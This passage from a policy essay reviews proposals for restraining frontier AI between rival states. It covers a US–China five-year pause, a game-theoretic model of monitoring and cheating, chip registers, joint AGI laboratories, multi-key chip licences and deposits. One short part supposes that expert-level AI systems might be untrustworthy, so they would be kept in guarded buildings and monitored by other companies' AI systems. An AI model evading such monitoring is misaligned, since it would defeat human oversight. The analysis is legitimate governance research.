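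Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign only once they take the danger very seriously, and modest inspection might then be enough to reassure them. But two governments can read the same evidence differently, and the one more confident in its own engineers would have more reason to cheat. If the United States or China cheated, the other would have to choose between tolerating the violation and attacking a nuclear power.

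## Plan A: a five-year pause between the United States and China

The draft treaty would stop AI development below today's frontier, whereas the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, would let it continue much further before pausing it. In July 2026, Thomas Larsen and five colleagues at the project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The two countries stop advancing their AI systems in 2035, at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The project's short announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

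The group has some access to policymakers. Vice President JD Vance read its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### What the two countries would agree

The scenario begins with several alarming AI releases that convince the American government it is losing control. It can't slow down alone without letting China catch up, so it proposes joint regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that China might accept because its leaders would share many of the same fears and would prefer an enforced tie to losing the race.

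Neither government would trust the other, so the agreement starts with chips. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other side could audit. The technology to monitor them does not exist yet, but the group thinks it could be ready in one or two years. Both countries would also open their AI research to each other.

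Companies would keep training more capable models in these data centres, under a limit that both governments raised together. The models would be available to everyone in the world. When the pause began, the governments would stop raising the limit, and huge numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on how to make superintelligence safe. These systems might not be trustworthy, so they would run in guarded buildings, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them.

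The limits would have to cover economic growth as well as AI models. If AI let the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by only 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The two governments would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both could monitor.

### The chips that stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent of its stock and used those chips for the most dangerous training it could manage, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

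That sounds optimistic next to the figures in the previous section. In the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, these would take 23 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits on a training run. But the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the hidden project would be tiny beside the legal ones. The two governments would also try to get most of their progress from larger training runs rather than from better methods, which a hidden project could copy.

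The hidden chips are one reason the pause has an end date. Astral Codex Ten gives two others. Arms control agreements tend to break down after some years, as New START and the Iran deal did. Chips and training methods also keep improving, and once somebody can train a dangerous model on ordinary university equipment, inspectors can't find every place where it might happen.

### A pause held together by the threat of a race

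If one country cheats during the pause and the other finds out, the simplest response is to start developing AI again. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies whether that threat alone could sustain a pause. Gan gives each country the following payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
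| Country advances | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

To get these figures, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to a country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, and a successful breakout takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So

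cooperation = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

breakout = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

race = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

waiting = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Both would prefer a mutual pause, which would give each of them 2.5.

The threat to resume the race is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. Carrying out the threat improves that country's own position, just as building matching missiles would.

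### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough

A country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 over cooperation, and one that gets caught in time loses 1.5. If detection always leads to a response, the formula from the earlier section gives a threshold probability of detection of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

Gan adds time to this calculation. Suppose monitoring turns up evidence of a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has a response window of w months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−m × w). For that to reach 32 per cent,

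m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be about 0.032. At that rate it would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, much longer than the window.

Monitoring this weak deters cheating because a country loses a lot if its cheating fails. A country that cheats has a 32 per cent chance of falling back to 1.0 and a 68 per cent chance of getting 3.2, so it can expect 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

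This may not reassure the other country much, because an attempt would still succeed about two times in three, so its safety depends on the rival never trying. If the rival's leaders came to value control at 5 instead of 4, which nobody outside their government would know, the threshold would rise to 39 per cent. Monitoring designed for 32 per cent would then no longer deter them.

Better monitoring is the obvious remedy, but Gan assigns it a cost of 27 × m for each country. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. With a 12-month window, that gives a 49 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time. A 90 per cent chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. In this example, the two governments would accept enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not enough to give either much reassurance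 that the other is complying.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's main example, one country leads by six months, but the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because the follower gets most of its progress by learning from the leader. Suppose both countries gain 10 points a month, and the follower, 60 points behind, gets 8 of its 10 points by copying and 2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down and needs about 12 months to close the gap instead of six.

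If both sides keep the pause, the gap stays the same but the number of chips grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts at the beginning. The leader then has less time to respond.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
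|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from a race is 1.0, so the countries will still fund enough monitoring to deter cheating at month 18, but not at month 24. The limit is month 18.9, when the window falls to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. After that, better monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth to them.

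If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could pay for twice as many findings, and a window of less than three and a half months would be enough. Cooperation would then last through month 31.8. Gan's pause ends at month 36, so a secret programme started after that point could not catch up before the scheduled restart, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months but would start with only 12, so they would never sign.

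Support for the agreement also ends earlier when governments decide slowly. If a government needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, support ends at month 14.8, and if it needs two months, at month 10.9.

A treaty with a fixed standard for inspectors could fail without anyone noticing. A rule that inspectors must find any secret programme within a year would be adequate on the first day. Twelve months later, a follower with a secret programme would overtake the leader in 8.6 months, so inspectors who took ten months to find it would meet the standard but be too late. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time or ending the pause earlier.

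If Plan A's pause began in January 2035, month 18.9 would fall in the summer of 2036, with more than three years of the pause left. Gan does not predict this. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. The model's pause also begins at an earlier stage than Plan A's, when AI can automate the engineering of new AI. The date means little by itself, but the reason for the deadline would apply to any pause during which compute keeps growing.

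The two governments could slow the growth of compute by limiting chip production. If compute stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would stay at 12 months. But Plan A depends on rapid growth in compute to make people rich. In the scenario, every citizen receives a compute-linked dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This growth in compute would account for much of the pause's appeal to voters, but it would also make the pause harder to enforce.

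Agreed safety research could also help. If inspectors confirmed that the follower did as much of it as the leader, cooperation would become safer and more valuable. In Gan's example, support for the agreement would then last through month 25.5.

### When the rivals draw level

Plan A would deliberately narrow the gap between the two countries through open research and a shared ceiling. This removes one motive for racing, but it also shortens the response window. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At Gan's baseline cost, monitoring would be too expensive from the start.

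If the countries were exactly equal, any secret progress would put the country that cheated ahead, so the agreement depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan measures that lead in months of progress at full, pre-pause speed. The agreement can't begin if a six-month lead is decisive, but it holds until month 12.4 if it takes a 12-month lead.

By the same formula, if compute kept doubling every six months during a five-year pause, each country would end with about 1,000 times as much as it had at the start, and research would run about 32 times as fast. A country could then make 12 months of progress in about 16 days.

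But a secret programme could do this only if it could use all the country's chips. Under Plan A, nearly all of them would be in audited data centres. With 1.5 per cent of the starting stock and no new chips, research would run at about an eighth of its original speed, by Gan's rule for the effect of compute. The same 12 months of progress would take almost 12 years, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade.

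The chip register is therefore more important to Plan A than Gan's results might suggest. If it works, a hidden project is slow, and the clock applies mainly to cheating inside the audited data centres or to a government that throws the inspectors out. In the second case the other country would know and could restart at once, but after five years, a week's delay would give the violator more than seven months of progress at the old speed.

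### How dangerous the race has to look

The threat to resume the race works only if governments think the race is dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that they would refuse to restart it. That range may be narrow.

Gan's payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance is 80 per cent in the paper's simulation of AI development, which takes its main risk estimates from the AI Futures Project. A government that believed the higher figure would rather let its rival get ahead than race. Its threat to race if the rival cheated would therefore be empty, and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the risk would be low enough to make the threat credible. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

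A much lower estimate of the danger creates the opposite problem. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the pause is worth less and so justifies less monitoring. Support ends almost at once, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

Both governments would also have to hold roughly the right view at the same time. The AI Futures Project hopes trustworthy AI forecasters will help persuade them. But a government that became convinced the race was too dangerous would have good reason to hide that conviction, because a rival that knew of it could cheat without fear of a response.

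### What the model leaves out

In Gan's model, inspectors' findings are always correct. Real inspectors would make mistakes, and any mistake could restart the race. If they raised one false alarm every five years on average, a five-year pause would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Each follow-up inspection would also use up part of the pause.

Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the risk that inspectors might see military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The model includes only two countries, which do not renegotiate or change how much they invest in chips. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since each side would have more to lose by cheating. Even when an agreement is possible, the two countries may race anyway, because each will advance if it expects the other to.

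The model also assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In one simulation, the follower does overtake, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the top level first, at month 39.6. A temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it while it lasted, such as for a cyberattack. If it couldn't, Gan's deadline for follower cheating would be too strict.

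### Smaller computers and models that already exist

The time on Gan's clock shortens as chips multiply, and better training methods would shorten it further. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, reviews several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Its estimates of the annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold.

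Even at the slowest rate, a threefold improvement each year, the gain over five years would be a factor of 243. A hidden 1.5 per cent of a country's chips could then do in 2040 what would have needed more than three and a half times its entire stock in 2035. At the fastest rate, the hidden chips could do most of what the entire 2035 stock could do after just one year.

These estimates come from an industry that is working hard to improve its methods. A pause would slow that work, and Plan A would steer companies away from it even before the pause began. But researchers in the audited data centres would still be studying how AI systems learn, with the help of vast numbers of expert-level AI systems. Some of their findings might make training more efficient, and a hidden project could read about them under the rules on open research. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible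 to reverse.

Barnett's larger disagreement with Plan A is about the point at which AI development should stop. He counts an AI system as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build another catastrophically dangerous system. He argues that governments should prevent anyone from training such systems, because controlling them afterwards is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A government also cannot prove to its rival that it has deleted every copy.

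Plan A would create these systems deliberately and rely on keeping them inside the data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the links out would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Making the links slow enough looks difficult for models of today's size. The best open models take up about a terabyte, so a link that took 20 years to copy one could carry only about 13 kilobits a second. That is slower than an old telephone modem and far too slow to serve the public. Much larger models would be easier to contain, and filters on outgoing data might help.

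The choice between the two proposals depends on how useful the expert-level systems would be. Larsen and colleagues want them because they think people are unlikely to make superintelligence safe without their help. If that is right, a solution would come too slowly if development stopped earlier. But if Barnett is right, a single theft or broken promise during a pause at the expert level could give either government a system that can do its own AI research.

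### Leaving the pause

A country that left Plan A's pause early would be in a stronger position than it was in 2035. It would have far more chips, a share of the expert-level AI systems on its own territory, and five years of its rival's published research. The planners of 1946 faced a smaller version of this problem when they proposed spreading atomic plants among countries.

A notice period would help only if the departing country's computers stayed under inspection or switched off until the period ended. Three months' notice, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would not protect the other countries if the departing one could keep using its chips and needed only 16 days to gain a decisive lead. The draft treaty's rule that a departing state must disable its chips therefore matters more in a late exit than in an early one, and is probably harder to enforce.

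A fixed end date has some advantages. In the final months of Gan's example, a secret programme could not overtake the leader before everyone restarted. A government may also accept five years of restraint more readily than an open-ended commitment that its successors might have to break. But a cheat could use the final months to get a head start on the race that follows. In the scenario, the two countries avoid such a race because they have solved the safety problem by 2040. If they haven't solved it by then, they will have to extend the pause just when the response window is shortest.

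### What the governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have not discussed anything like this in public. In September 2026, as Berkowitz reported, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, which the American government calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government's statement calls the "China–U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could prevent a misunderstanding about an accident or a cyberattack, but it does not limit what either country may build. The agreement Scott Bessent described in November, to keep humans involved in major military decisions, does not limit this either.

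Neither government has an obvious body to carry out a pause or to take an inspector's report of something odd in a data centre. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release, or talking with China about risk. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, but it is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, at least eight ministries, regulators and security bodies share responsibility, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems.

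The engineers who would build the monitoring tools also need to know what the governments want to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group that develops such tools, lists claims that governments might want to check, for example that a data centre is running only a model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data. Some tools can check many claims, but others work for only one. Amodo is asking companies and governments which claims matter most. It has a professional interest in the answer, but the point is reasonable, since Plan A's devices would need a year or two of work after somebody decided what they should check.

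Political support is uncertain in both countries. Bessent sees an American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, and Plan A would give up that lead. Semafor reported early criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and wants the benefits of AI without the risks.

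The doubts about China are harder to answer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the assumption that Chinese leaders will want the deal once they understand superintelligence. They might understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry they control to a stronger international one. Joining would expose sensitive research, restrict military development and weaken the Communist Party's control. Friedman argues that verification can't create a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

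Gan's model supports part of this objection. If the leader expected to win 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from a breakout. Support for the agreement would end at month 2.9 instead of 18.9. If the United States is the leader, American negotiators would need to offer China more than relief from a race it might lose. Plan A offers a shared ceiling and access to the best models, but Friedman argues that Chinese leaders may value their independence more than either.

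## Joint AI laboratories, shared chip keys and forfeited deposits

Plan A relies on each government being willing to restart a dangerous race if it catches the other cheating. Some other designs try to remove the need for that decision. Rivals could own the technology jointly, so that a cheating government could do less alone, or they could arrange in advance for a violator to lose something without a vote or a war.

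### Urenco and the fuel bank

Governments have shared ownership of uranium enrichment for more than fifty years. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, runs plants in all three countries and in New Mexico. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German power companies own the rest. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously before anyone else receives the technology, and the treaty forbids the joint plants from making weapons-grade uranium.

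Unlike the Atomic Development Authority that American planners wanted in 1946, Urenco has no monopoly, so other countries can build their own plants. A host government could also still seize the plant on its territory. None of the partners has tried, but they are close allies with little reason to.

The treaty did not stop the knowledge from leaking. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he spent time at the Almelo plant translating German reports on a new centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with Dutch and German designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge, which the 2015 deal limited, descends from one of the stolen designs.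 A national company with careless subcontractors might have lost its secrets too, but pooling the work let one thief reach the designs of two countries. Urenco has since been more careful, and supplies centrifuges to New Mexico on "black box" terms, under which the Americans get the enriched uranium without learning how to build the machines.

The IAEA owns a simpler shared asset, a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that it has kept since 2019 at a metal works in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. That is enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from the reserve at the market price if exceptional circumstances have cut off its normal supply, it accepts full safeguards, and the IAEA's Board has no open question about its compliance. The reserve weakens the argument that a country needs its own enrichment plant in case its suppliers fail to deliver.

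But the bank controls only a stock of fuel. Buyers do not have to give up enrichment, and the reserve would not last long in a country with ten reactors. The bank also has little to offer a government that wants centrifuges for reasons other than fuel. Iran kept enriching uranium even though Russia supplied the fuel for its power station at Bushehr.

### One laboratory with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) was an early proposal for a joint AI laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. The consortium would be the only body allowed to train a model with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling that MIRI later proposed for everyone in its draft treaty. Member governments would make cloud companies block larger training runs, and would restrict chip exports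 to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and look for equally capable designs that were provably safe. It would build more capable models only after it had found them. Members would share the results, beginning with discoveries in fields such as medicine. Sharing such discoveries with one more country costs almost nothing.

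The laboratory would protect the models by staying off the internet and dividing its scientists into separate groups. The scientists would undergo background checks and could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. The project is a poor example because Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design that the Soviet Union copied for its first bomb.

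Research might be even harder to contain than the models. If the laboratory found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet findings before sharing them even with member states, and would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. These limits make sense for security, but members excluded from the research would have to trust those conducting it, and a rival great power is unlikely to accept that.

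The proposal has no rules for voting or for responding to a seizure, and it does not address whether governments would accept such a ban.

### A company owned by governments

Forethought, a research group, has filled many of these gaps by borrowing from Intelsat, the organisation that set up the world's satellite telephone and television network. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of the network in 1964 although it could have built it alone. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over some European members. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 per cent more, which Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969. In 1973,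 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. Its author describes it as a work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important suppliers to the chip industry. China could join later. The table compares this "Intelsat for AGI" with the earlier proposal.

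| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Member states jointly, under a treaty | United States 52%, other founders 15%, countries in good standing 10%, other investors 23% |
| Voting | No rules proposed | By share, with a two-thirds majority for major decisions |
| Forbidden to others | Training above about 10^24 FLOP | Training above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval |
| Security | An isolated site, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories | Encrypted weights, with each founder holding a part |
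| Benefits | Discoveries and economic gains for all members | Profits by share, with some profits and limited access for countries that obey the training limit |
| Response to a seizure | No rules proposed | Founders can switch off data centres and refuse to decrypt the weights |

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone and block any major one, including enforcement against itself. Its partners' power to block major decisions depends on details that Forethought has not settled. Companies may buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but get no votes. If they bought all 23 per cent and the remaining shares all carried votes, the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The main text protects the partners' power to block by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in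 the appendix omits that condition.

China would get little by staying outside and obeying the training limit. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the profits, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the profits. It could join and buy more shares, and votes, but under rules that the United States and its allies had already written.

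### What a seizure would gain

Forethought's main safeguards are meant to prevent an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders could use kill switches on the data centres. If the American government seized the data centres on its soil, it would have half the chips but only one founder's part of the encrypted weights. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

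This is much better protection than the planners of 1946 could offer, because an enrichment plant would still work for whoever seized it. But the weights are most exposed while the model is running, since the chips need them in a usable form. A government that controlled the building might extract them from the chips, or disable the kill switch before the other founders reacted. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

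Joint ownership also concentrates power, because a single project has no competitors. Forethought counts this among its main doubts about the plan, but argues that countries in a coalition would insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. That seems right about the founding countries, but they would have less reason to protect everyone else.

The United States would also give up some of its lead. Forethought argues that it would get much in return, including money, foreign talent and first claim on the best chips, and would still control most decisions. Its allies could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make chips. Intelsat is only limited evidence that these incentives would be enough. The United States shared the satellite network partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. Armed forces also kept their own satellites, whereas an AGI project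 would have to share the strategically sensitive part too.

The larger difficulty is that the plan unites allies but leaves out their main rival, China. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would attempt alone. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts because a big lead would give the project time to pause at dangerous moments. The Chinese government might see the project as the bid for dominance that MAIM's supporters expect states to sabotage.

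### Chips that need several signatures

Rival governments unwilling to share a laboratory might still share control of the chips. Each government would run its own projects, but its chips would work only while they held a valid operating licence, a coded message that expires after a set time. Every key-holder would have to sign each licence with a secret digital key. If one of them stopped signing, the chips would stop working when their current licences expired.

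Britain and the United States used a similar system of shared keys for the American Thor missiles stationed in Britain around 1960. Launching one required both a British officer's key and an American officer's key.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how each bloc could hold a veto over much of the other's AI computing, or a narrower veto over training runs beyond the current frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the narrower kind, in which the chips for a large training run start only after every party has approved the work. Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use the veto often. They think a country falling behind would use it as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, which they compare to a less explosive form of MAIM.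 A veto would also be easier to reverse than sabotage, because a government could start signing approvals again.

The length of the licence determines how much computation a violator could complete in a breakout. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in thirty days. A thirty-day licence would therefore stop a run of 10^27 FLOP about a quarter of the way through, but it would be far too long to enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Even with a one-day licence, the same chips could perform more than eight times that amount. With very short licences, a network fault or a diplomatic quarrel could also shut down ordinary AI services within hours.

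### What exists and what is still research

Many commercial chips already have secure areas that check software and keep secret keys. Some Nvidia AI chips can also run code that two parties have approved without showing either party the other's data. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that these chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

A lock between rival governments would have to be much stronger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof case around the AI chip, with a second processor inside that checks what the chip is doing. The design would have to be public and able to resist attacks by states, and engineers still have several technical problems to solve. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. Later estimates of "several years" seem safer to plan on,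 especially as both sides would have to trust the result.

To build that trust, each side could make its own checking processor. The device would contain both and would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Each side could also make a protective case, with one fitted inside the other.

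Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices. But a thief may need only one compromised device to steal a model, and inspectors would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large forbidden training run than at preventing theft.

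### When a key-holder abuses the key

A government could refuse to sign licences because of a tariff dispute, or demand concessions on something unrelated to AI. The more key-holders there are, the more likely this becomes. If five governments each had a 5 per cent chance of abusing their veto in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips run if any one of several major states signs a license. Nobody could then switch off a country's chips unless all those states agreed. This protects users from a single hostile government, but if the states that matter most, the United States and China, both held keys, each could license its own violation. Adding a neutral third keyholder and requiring two of the three to sign would prevent this, though both powers would have to trust the third party to resist pressure.

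A safer compromise might be to limit what the veto can stop. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips should always work freely in small clusters and should continue to run models that the parties have already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using its AI system while governments argued about a new training run.

A chip lock is more dangerous if it works on only one side. A state that secretly found a flaw and unlocked its own chips could race ahead while refusing to approve any change that would unlock the others. Only the states that had kept the agreement would still have locked chips. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for chips with built-in rules, and it applies to licences too. They therefore think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, because the other side could respond to a violation immediately.

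They illustrate the incentives with a state that values winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power and has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it cheats first. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe, while complying is worth 1. A risk of about 11 per cent is then enough to make complying the better choice. But if a flaw in its rival's locks raised its chance of winning to 95 per cent, the risk would have to be about 30 per cent to have the same effect. Automatic enforcement can therefore make cheating more tempting than inspection does.

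### Reassurance from the leader

These designs restrain several states at once. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do alone if it were about to gain a decisive lead and its rivals were considering a preventive attack. The United States would have to convince its rivals that it would not use the lead to destroy their independence.

They see two main difficulties. A cost that looks large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made vastly richer. Leaders also change, and a government that sincerely promises restraint may want something else once it has overwhelming power.

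A government can better show good intentions by putting down a deposit that it loses only if it breaks its promise. Simply spending money would not help, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it prepared. In their model, a deposit reassures the rival only if it is worth at least as much to an aggressive government as what that government could gain by using its lead.

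The model assumes that the United States gains a decisive lead, but a real rival would be less certain of this. In the earlier example of sabotage, a state gained by attacking if it put the chance of a real bid for dominance above 5 per cent. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI can give such power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give 8 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American measures halve the chance of abuse, the total falls to 4 per cent and the rival does not attack. This seems to be the best argument for combining several imperfect measures.

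### Deposits and automatic losses

A deposit needs an independent third party to hold it. Rival governments have deposited money this way. When Iran released its American hostages in 1981, the two countries put $1 billion of Iranian funds into an account in the Netherlands to pay successful American claims, and Iran promised to top the account up whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so for about a decade and then stopped. The arrangement secured the money already deposited, but not Iran's promise to add more.

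Patell and Guest think computing power would make a better deposit than cash. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A government that deposited cash could wait to get it back and then attack, but a deposit of chips would not need a return date. Chips might also become more valuable as AI improves, which would help the deposit's value keep up with the temptation to attack.

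Hosting the chips would be dangerous. An American government ready to attack a rival might attack the host too, though it would have to strike both at once to keep the chips. The host could also threaten to keep the chips during an unrelated dispute. The deposit would have to be enormous to matter, and it is hard to imagine Congress approving that.

Automatic degradation would work without a third party. A switch might, for example, cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this with snapback, but a switch could act without a complaint from any government. It would need very reliable sensors, because a rival that faked the signal could disable American defences. An override would reduce that danger, but it would also let an aggressive government escape the penalty. The United States might also build new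 systems without the switch.

Weapons could have similar limits built in. A missile might be designed not to work inside another country's airspace, or to fire only after an attack. A rival would have to check that the limits were real and that they covered most of the American arsenal.

Ordinary laws would be easier to adopt, though weaker. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but the law would have to cover short attacks. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat lasting more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over sooner.

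Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up enough sovereignty today to accept the more drastic measures, and far from obvious that it should. They would consider these measures only if the danger of preventive war became much greater. By then, reassurance might not satisfy the rivals. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country falling behind may prefer to demand a balance of power while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain for one.
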